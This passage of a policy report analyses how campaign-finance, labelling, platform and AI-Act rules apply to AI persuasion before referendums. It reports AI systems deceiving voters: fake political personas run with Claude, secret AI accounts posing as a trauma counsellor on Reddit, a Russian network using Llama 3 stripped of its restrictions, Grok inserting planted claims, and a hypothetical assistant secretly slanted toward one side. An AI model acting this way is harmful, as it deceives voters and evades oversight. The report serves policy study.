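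Most committees of this kind would reach California's $2,000 threshold. It is less clear whether the chatbot would have to name the committee's largest donors, because the state's advertising rules cover general or public communications, and each conversation with a chatbot is private and different. The EU's definition of political advertising seems to fit better, since it includes messages that a campaign spreads by any means to influence a referendum, whatever they cost.

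### A foreign group with a cheap chatbot

Suppose a group abroad builds a similar chatbot from a freely available model and spreads the link through fake accounts and sympathetic websites. It takes no donations, buys no advertisements and gives itself a Swiss-sounding name.

| Rule | Committee that pays for a chatbot | Foreign group with a cheap one |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss disclosure | Applies above 50,000 francs, in federal votes only | Applies only above the same amount, which the group may never reach |
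| Swiss ban on foreign donations | Applies once the committee has to disclose | Does not cover the group's own spending |
| American federal ban on foreign money | Does not cover ballot measures | Does not cover ballot measures |
| California's ban on foreign money | Stops the committee from taking foreign donations | Covers the group's spending, with no minimum |
| American contribution limits | None for ballot measures | None for ballot measures |
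| British spending limits | Apply, but allow a huge number of conversations | Allow up to £10,000, because a foreign group can't register |
| EU political advertising rules | Probably require a label, whatever the cost | Probably require a label, which the group can ignore |

California's ban is the strictest of these rules for the foreign group because it applies from the first dollar. But the section that creates the ban sets the fine at the amount the offender contributed or spent, so a group that had 10,000 conversations at five cents each would face a fine of $500 under it. Other penalties may be available, but the state would have to find out who ran the chatbot and then collect the money abroad.

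Britain's threshold has a similar weakness. A foreign group could legally spend £10,000 on a referendum, enough for about 260,000 AI conversations if it did not have to pay to get people's attention.

Lower thresholds would help with the committee but do little about the foreign group, which has no reason to file an honest report. A trigger based on reach would be more useful than one based on money. For example, an organisation could have to register and name its sponsors once its chatbot had discussed a ballot measure with 10,000 people. The count would come from the operator's logs, much as spending figures now come from bank records. Honest committees would comply, but to enforce the rule against a hidden foreign operator, the authorities would need help from the companies whose services it used.

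A label inside the conversation would also work better for chatbots than an entry in a register, because someone talking with a chatbot called "Fair Pensions" is unlikely to stop and look up its donors. If the chatbot had to begin by naming its three largest funders, the user would know who they were before hearing the arguments.

### The free-speech objection

Rules that apply to inexpensive speech also apply to people who have little money. In 1988 Margaret McIntyre of Ohio handed out leaflets against a local school tax that was going to a vote. Some were signed only "concerned parents and tax payers", and the state fined her $100 for leaving out her name. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court overturned the fine and held that the Constitution protects anonymous leaflets of this kind. Today, someone in her position might use a chatbot to make the same case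 to neighbours.

Paperwork alone can deter small groups. In Colorado, neighbours who opposed joining a nearby town put up signs and sent out postcards, and had to register as an issue committee although they had raised less than $1,000. A federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that the burden on such a small group was unconstitutional. A rule requiring registration from the first dollar, to catch cheap chatbots, would probably fail for the same reason.

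Disclosure can also expose donors to retaliation. After California voted against same-sex marriage in 2008, activists published an online map with the names and addresses of people who had funded the winning side, and some donors reported threats and boycotts. This is an argument for naming only large donors, as Switzerland does, and for exempting people who can show that they are in danger.

Supporters of disclosure answer that it doesn't stop anyone from speaking. The Supreme Court has accepted this for larger campaigns, and in *Citizens United* eight of the nine justices upheld disclosure while a majority struck down limits on corporate spending. A threshold based on reach would also exempt people like McIntyre, who could talk with a few hundred neighbours through a chatbot without registering. The operator of a system that had spoken with 10,000 voters would have to name its sponsors.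 The exact number would be arbitrary, as the 50,000-franc threshold already is.

The objection to spending limits is stronger, because a limit stops a campaign from addressing more voters. It also protects whoever is already well known, since an unfamiliar group has to spend money to be heard. Defenders of the British rules reply that voters benefit from hearing a similar amount from both sides. Cheap AI persuasion weakens both arguments. If a small group can afford to address everyone, it needs less protection from rich opponents, and a spending limit does less to keep the two sides equal.

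Foreign speakers have a weaker claim to take part. In *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), a federal court upheld the federal ban on foreign spending in elections because a political community may reserve its decisions for its members. But the court stressed that the ban did not stop foreigners from speaking about issues, and a ballot measure is both an issue and a decision. Voters may also want to hear from people abroad whom their decision will affect. For example, EU governments had a legitimate interest in the Swiss population cap because it could have ended free movement for their citizens.

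Switzerland has so far preferred to answer foreign propaganda rather than ban it. When the EU banned the Russian state broadcaster RT in 2022, the Federal Council declined to follow, arguing that countering false statements with facts was more effective. Swiss journalists can read and rebut an article on RT's website more easily than thousands of private conversations with AI chatbots.

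## Rules on AI-made messages, platforms and AI companies

Because AI persuasion can cost so little, lawmakers have begun to regulate the message, the platform that carries it and the company whose model wrote it. Two cases help to test such rules. In the first, an unknown operator runs several hundred AI accounts on social media that pose as ordinary citizens and argue against a law during the four weeks before a vote. In the second, a popular AI assistant answers questions about the same law accurately but explains the No side's case more fully, either because of its training or because someone at the company wanted it to.

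### Labels on AI-made messages

The European Union has one of the broadest labelling laws, Article 50 of its AI Act, which began to apply in August 2026, with extra time for some existing systems. Companies must tell people when they are talking with an AI system, and must put machine-readable marks in the text, images, audio and video that their systems produce. Anyone who publishes a deepfake in a professional capacity must disclose that it is artificial. AI-written text on matters of public interest also needs a label, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A campaign committee can therefore avoid labelling a leaflet if a staff member checks it and the committee puts its name on it.

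California's rule for campaigns is narrower. Since 2025, committees have had to include the words "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence" in any advertisement that contains realistic AI-made images, audio or video. The rule covers ballot measures as well as candidates, but it leaves out text, which is most of what a chatbot produces. A Californian law from 2018 applies more directly to the anonymous accounts. It bans using a bot to influence a vote while misleading people about whether it is a bot. Switzerland has no comparable general duty.

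The most relevant experiment on labels used policy questions much like those on a ballot. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford University showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as paying college athletes. They told some participants that an AI had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages moved opinion by almost 10 points on a 100-point scale. The labels made no detectable difference to this effect, although nearly everyone who saw one believed it. With about 530 people per group, the study could have missed a difference of two or three points, but probably not a large one.

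Labels seem to work better on images and recordings. In *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* (2025), Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues tested several labels on 7,579 Americans, and every label reduced belief in the content's claims. Labels that only identified the content as AI-made had little effect on whether people intended to share it, while warnings that it could mislead had a larger effect.

These results are compatible because a voter can judge an argument about insurance premiums without knowing who wrote it, whereas a video of a politician taking a bribe is evidence only if it is real. But even a clear warning doesn't cancel the effect of a fake. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Many still relied on the confession when judging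 guilt, including some who had believed the warning.

Labelling rules can make honest campaigners less credible. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) tested headlines on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or written by a human. A small committee that labels an accurate AI-assisted leaflet may lose some credibility this way, which an operator who ignores the law would avoid.

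### Bans on deepfakes and political lies

In September 2024 California passed two laws against deceptive election content. AB 2839 let people sue anyone who maliciously spread certain deepfakes, mainly in the 120 days before an election. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove such content within 72 hours of a report.

Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, challenged AB 2655 and AB 2839, and companies including X joined the litigation. Kohls had published a spoof of a Kamala Harris campaign video with an AI imitation of her voice. AB 2839 allowed parody only with a label at least as large as any other text in the video, and on Kohls's video that label would have filled the screen. In August 2025 a federal judge, John Mendez, struck down both laws. He found that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post.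 He also found that AB 2839 violated the constitutional right to free speech because it singled out political content when the state could have relied on less restrictive remedies, such as fact-checking and replies.

The laws would have done little to protect votes on ballot measures anyway, because they covered only fake depictions of candidates, officials and voting equipment. A campaign against a health measure would have more use for a video of an invented nurse describing patients dying under a similar law elsewhere, which neither law would have stopped.

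American courts have also rejected laws against lying about ballot measures. In 1991 opponents of an initiative on assisted dying in Washington State distributed a leaflet warning that people's eye doctors could kill them. The state took the campaign to court for making false statements, but Washington's Supreme Court struck down the law behind the case in 1998, nearly seven years after the vote. In Minnesota, groups that campaigned against school taxes challenged a law that made it a crime to spread deliberate or reckless falsehoods about a ballot question, and a federal appeals court struck it down in 2014. One of the court's concerns was that anyone could file a complaint, so a campaign could use the law to tie up its opponents just before a vote.

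Switzerland may soon have the same argument. Swissinfo reported in September 2026 that a parliamentary initiative, a proposal from within parliament, would make political lying a criminal offence. It is a long way from taking effect, because committees of both chambers normally have to approve the idea before anyone drafts a law.

The offence would be hard to apply to real campaigns. For the June 2026 posters about skilled immigrants, a prosecutor would have to prove both which workers Switzerland needs and that the campaigners knew their 10% figure was false. In most campaigns, both sides use figures like this. Identifiable committees and politicians would be the most likely to face charges, because the police would first have to find whoever runs an anonymous account.

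Civil courts can act much faster when a deepfake shows a real person and the publisher is known. Shortly before the Swiss parliamentary election of October 2023, Andreas Glarner of the Swiss People's Party posted an AI-made video in which a Green politician, Sibel Arslan, seemed to urge people to vote for his party. Arslan obtained an emergency order from a court in Basel, and Glarner had to delete the video within days. The court needed no special law on political deepfakes, because Swiss civil law already protects people against misuse of their image. This remedy doesn't help against the invented nurse, because there is no real person who could sue.

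Lawmakers find sexualised deepfakes easier to ban. In June 2026 the lower chamber of the Swiss parliament called for a law requiring AI companies to prevent their models from generating them, with a body to test compliance, according to Netzwoche's *Nationalrat fordert Massnahmen gegen sexualisierte KI-Deepfakes* (2026). These fakes have little value as political speech, and a tester can recognise one without knowing about the measure on the ballot. A ban could also indirectly protect debate before a vote if it spares politicians some of the abuse that drives people out of public life.

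### The Swiss bill on large platforms

In October 2025 the Swiss government published a draft law on social networks and search engines, closely based on the EU's Digital Services Act. *Vorentwurf des Bundesgesetzes über Kommunikationsplattformen und Suchmaschinen* (2025), by the Federal Office of Communications (BAKOM), explains it article by article. The law would cover commercial services that at least 10% of Swiss residents (currently about 900,000 people) use each month. The government said it left out smaller services because the large ones influence public debate.

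Platforms would have to label paid advertising, including political advertising, and keep it in a publicly searchable archive. They would not have to reveal who paid for it, and they could remove an advertisement from the archive a year after it last ran. Capozzi's study of Swiss political advertising covered almost five years, which would be impossible with an archive that kept advertisements only for the legal minimum.

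Users would be able to choose recommendations that don't depend on their personal profile. Research institutions and civil society organisations would get a right to platform data, which could help them estimate how many voters the bots of June 2026 reached.

The draft would require companies to assess every year whether their services harm elections and votes, the formation of public opinion or users' rights, but not to reduce any harm they found. It creates no new crimes and doesn't let the authorities remove posts directly. According to the law firm Bär & Karrer (2025), a company that broke the rules could face a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover or, in serious cases, a temporary block on its service.

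Of 214 responses to the public consultation, 136 were favourable and 53 unfavourable, according to an October 2026 update to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat will mehr Jugendschutz in geplanter Plattformregulierung* (2023). Google, Meta, the Swiss People's Party and the centre-right liberal FDP rejected the draft. Opponents' reasons included concern for freedom of opinion and information, according to *Bundesrat will Jugendschutz ausbauen*, a report by the trade magazine persoenlich.com.

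The government then announced several changes, which Swissinfo's *Switzerland plans tougher social media rules to protect youth* (2026) also covered. The law would expressly include AI search engines. Companies would have to reduce risks as well as assess them, but only risks to minors, who can't vote in federal ballots. Users could report any content they considered unlawful, whereas the draft had limited reporting to hate speech and similar offences.

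If parliament also made political lying a crime, each side in a campaign could use this wider procedure to report the other's posts as unlawful. BAKOM acknowledges that companies already have a reason to delete too much, because they can be liable for leaving an unlawful post online but not for removing a lawful one. The draft would give users the right to an explanation and a complaint procedure, but in the last week of a campaign, a complaint may succeed only after most people have voted.

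The draft does not cover private chats, including those on WhatsApp and Telegram. The Digital Society Initiative, a research network at the University of Zurich, warned that many very large closed groups would also fall outside the law, making the law easy to avoid. The Initiative also wanted some of the duties to apply to non-commercial services.

The law would not cover a committee's own chatbot, because its conversations are private and it would hardly attract 900,000 users a month. The law would presumably cover AI overviews as part of a large search engine. General assistants are harder to classify, because the draft defines a search engine as a service whose main purpose is to search the internet, and people also use assistants to write letters and plan holidays. Parliament could settle this by stating that the law covers an assistant if enough people use it to find information.

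The EU's Digital Services Act goes further and requires very large platforms to reduce risks to elections, but enforcement can come late. On 24 November 2024, a little-known candidate, Călin Georgescu, won the first round of Romania's presidential election after heavy promotion on TikTok. Romania's constitutional court annulled the vote on 6 December. The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok 11 days later.

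The Swiss government plans to send its bill to parliament by the end of June 2027. Opponents could then collect signatures to force a referendum on the finished law, so the law is unlikely to apply before 2028.

### The Internet Initiative

A cross-party committee wants to put stronger duties into the Swiss constitution through a popular initiative known as the Internet Initiative. The Federal Chancellery announced it on 2 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Popular Initiative for Protection of Fundamental Rights and Democracy* (2026). The signature form, the Initiativkomitee's *Zum Schutz der Grundrechte und der Demokratie im digitalen Raum* (2026), gives the full text. Platforms, search engines and companies that generate content with AI would have to limit the "systemic risks" of manipulation of democratic decisions, particularly through disinformation or algorithmic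 amplification. They would also have to examine complaints free of charge, take any necessary action and report on it publicly.

The initiative would require companies to limit the risk to votes, whereas the government's bill would only require them to assess it. The initiative also names AI providers and sets no minimum number of users, so its duties could apply to a committee's chatbot. But the text doesn't define manipulation, so parliament would have to do so in a later law. Deliberately false accounts of a measure would probably count, but an accurate assistant that gives one side more space might not. A broad definition could make companies refuse to discuss ballot measures, and voters who find the official booklet difficult would lose a useful source of help.

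The sponsors have until 3 September 2027 to collect 100,000 signatures. The population cap came to a vote 26 months after its sponsors handed in their signatures. If this initiative's sponsors use all their time and the vote takes as long to follow, it would be held in about November 2029. Parliament would still have to write the details afterwards.

Voters could be unusually open to persuasion in this campaign. The committee includes Social Democrats and Greens, but also politicians from the People's Party and the FDP, even though both of those parties rejected the milder government bill. If the parties are divided or give unexpected advice, voters will have weaker cues than usual. Voters are also less familiar with "systemic risks" than with immigration.

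The companies that the initiative would regulate would also be explaining it to voters. Google opposed the government's bill, and its AI overview might be the first thing many people read about the initiative. If Google spent more than 50,000 francs on a No campaign, it would have to disclose its budget. But a slightly unfavourable overview would require no campaign spending, would not appear in any register, and could arise without anyone intending it. This vote would therefore be a good occasion to repeat the audit of AI overviews and measure how balanced they are.

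### AI systems meant to influence a vote

The EU's AI Act also regulates some systems by purpose. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems intended to influence the result of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. These systems are allowed, but the provider has to assess and reduce risks, document how the system works, arrange human oversight and enter the system in a public EU database. Providers of this type of system check their own compliance, without an outside inspector.

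A chatbot built to win votes for one side of a referendum fits this description well. The committee that launches it could be responsible even if a large company supplied the model, because the Act treats anyone who puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use as its provider.

The duty to keep logs may be the most useful one for popular votes. Providers must keep the system's automatic records for at least six months. If these are detailed enough, a court or regulator might be able to find out what the chatbot told voters.

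The Act exempts systems whose output voters don't see directly, such as tools that organise or optimise a campaign. Software that plans canvassing routes poses little danger, but a campaign could also use AI to identify the 20,000 voters most likely to change their minds and write scripts for volunteers to read to them. It is unclear whether hearing the AI's arguments from a volunteer counts as direct exposure, and a campaign would have an incentive to argue that it doesn't.

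A general assistant probably falls outside the rule as well. Under the Act, a system's purpose depends mainly on what the provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents, and no company advertises its assistant as a way to change votes. If an employee secretly set the assistant to favour a No vote, regulators would have to discover this before they could argue that the system's real purpose was different.

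These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Systems already on the market by then will generally be exempt until their providers change the design significantly, so a campaign chatbot released before that date for a single referendum might never have to comply.

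Another part of the Act applies to the most capable general-purpose models, however they are used. Their developers must assess and reduce systemic risks. The EU's voluntary code of practice for meeting this duty, published in July 2025, lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. The code could lead companies to test how persuasive a model is before release, but voters won't learn from such tests whether an assistant is neutral on a particular ballot measure.

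The Act doesn't govern a chatbot aimed only at voters in Switzerland or California, since neither is in the EU. A company that changes its assistant for the EU might make the same changes elsewhere to save effort. BAKOM's report found that this couldn't be relied on with the Digital Services Act. An economic study for the Swiss government predicted that platforms would extend EU rules to Switzerland only where this was cheaper than leaving Switzerland out.

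### What AI companies allow

AI companies have their own rules on political use. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference". Taken literally, this bans a small committee from using ChatGPT to draft an honest leaflet. OpenAI's separate guidelines for how its models should behave are looser. They allow general persuasive political writing but rule out content designed to manipulate particular people or groups.

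Anthropic used to ban campaign material too, but relaxed its policy in September 2025 to permit more political writing and research. It still prohibits uses that are "deceptive or disruptive to democratic processes, or involve voter and campaign targeting". Google's generative AI policy, as revised in December 2024, bans misleading claims about democratic processes when they are meant to deceive, but doesn't ban campaigning as such.

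The anonymous accounts would break all three policies. An openly labelled campaign chatbot would break OpenAI's policy and might also break Anthropic's, depending on whether it targets voters. The policies bind users because users accept them as terms of service, and a company can change its policy at any time.

AI companies have not always enforced their rules on campaign material. In August 2023 the Washington Post asked ChatGPT for a message encouraging suburban women in their forties to vote for Donald Trump. The chatbot wrote it, although OpenAI's rules at the time prohibited campaign material aimed at specific groups. Later persuasion experiments unintentionally tested enforcement on a much larger scale, and the models argued political positions when researchers told them to. Academic research is a legitimate use, but a model can't easily distinguish a researcher's instructions from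 the same instructions sent by a campaign.

Besides having the model refuse requests, companies can enforce their policies by looking for suspicious patterns across many requests and closing the accounts responsible. In April 2025 Anthropic reported that a commercial operator had used Claude to run more than 100 fake political personas on Facebook and X for several clients. Claude wrote the personas' comments and decided when each one should comment on, like or share real people's posts. The personas had interacted with tens of thousands of genuine accounts, though none of their content went viral. Anthropic banned the operator. The case is close to the first of the two examples above. Anthropic could see that one customer controlled all the personas, while the platforms and voters could not.

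An operator can avoid this by running a model on its own computers, where no AI company can see the requests or close the account. Recorded Future, a security company, reported in 2025 that CopyCop, a Russian network of hundreds of fake news websites, was using versions of Meta's freely available Llama 3 that it had modified to remove the model's restrictions. Downloadable models can also be almost as persuasive as those run by AI companies, as Hackenburg and colleagues showed with the laptop-sized model they trained.

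Stricter company policies therefore mainly affect people who use commercial services and don't hide what they are doing. They make influence operations somewhat harder, because the operator needs more technical skill. But if companies enforced a complete ban on campaigning, well-resourced groups could switch to running their own models, while neighbourhood committees would lose a cheap way to write leaflets.

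### How companies test for slant

Companies also test their assistants for political bias. In November 2025 Anthropic published a method that uses 1,350 pairs of requests for help, with the two requests in each pair written from opposite sides of an issue. Another AI model judges whether the two answers show similar care. By this measure Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94% of pairs, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI had published its own test, with about 500 questions, a month earlier. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed signs of political bias.

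These tests are useful for finding a general leaning, but both focus on American politics. A model could score 97% and still give a lopsided account of a Swiss law on civilian service, because the test has no questions about that law. Each company also designed its own test and decided what counted as bias.

Outside tests have found larger problems. Before the Dutch parliamentary election of October 2025, the Dutch Data Protection Authority gave four chatbots profiles of voters who matched different parties' positions and asked for voting advice. The chatbots' first choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in 56% of cases, although the profiles matched many other parties. The authority published its warning about a week before the election. It needed no new powers to run the test, so a Swiss or Californian office could do the same for a ballot measure.

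### The network and the assistant

Applied to the two cases, the rules look like this.

| Rule | Anonymous AI accounts | Slanted assistant | Lawful speech it burdens | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels | The operator can ignore them | Users already know they are talking with AI | Accurate AI-assisted leaflets lose credibility | Immediate for those who comply |
| Bans on deepfakes and lies | Catch some posts, but not opinions | Miss accurate answers | Parody, exaggeration and disputed figures | Days for an emergency order, often years for a final ruling |
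| Swiss platform bill | Helps researchers study the accounts | Covers overviews and perhaps assistants, but requires only a report | Posts that platforms delete to be safe | Yearly reports, mostly after the vote |
| Internet Initiative | Platforms would have to limit the risk | AI companies would have to limit the risk | Depends on how parliament defines manipulation | Depends on the later law |
| EU high-risk rule | Applies on paper if the operator can be found | Applies only if influencing votes is the intended purpose | Paperwork for small campaigns | Duties apply before launch |
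| AI companies' policies | Work unless the operator runs its own model | The company checks itself | Ordinary campaign writing, under a strict policy | Hours or days once someone notices |

Rules that depend on the operator's cooperation do not work against anonymous accounts, which leaves detection to the platforms. Platforms can look for accounts that behave alike without deciding whether their arguments are true, but this is difficult when each account writes differently and replies to what people say. From November 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Some accounts invented personal histories, including one as a trauma counsellor. The accounts together posted more than 1,700 comments over about four months, and the forum's volunteer moderators found out only when the researchers told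 them.

Platforms could require proof that a real person stands behind each account. This would make a network of fake accounts much more expensive to run, but it would remove the protection that anonymity gives to people who fear their employer or neighbours. A milder rule would let anyone post anonymously but limit how many strangers an unverified account could reply to in a day. Ordinary users would rarely notice such a limit, and a platform could introduce it for just the few weeks before a vote. The limit would slow down an operator with enough accounts but not stop them.

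The main problem with a slanted assistant is detecting the slant. Crude interference is usually easy to spot. In May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects. Users noticed almost at once. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the assistant's instructions, which it corrected and began publishing. A slant that appeared only in answers about one ballot measure, and never included a false statement, could easily go undetected until voting day.

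Publishing the instructions takes little effort and does not burden speech by voters or campaigns. If the published version is the one in use, it would reveal an instruction to favour one side, but not a bias from training. Repeated independent tests that compare answers with the official arguments could find either kind of bias. Neither the Swiss draft nor the EU's high-risk rule requires companies to allow such tests during a campaign. A law that did so would also need to set a deadline for responding to a serious imbalance. Swiss voters cast postal ballots in the three to four weeks before the official date, so a correction that takes two weeks would come too late for many of them.
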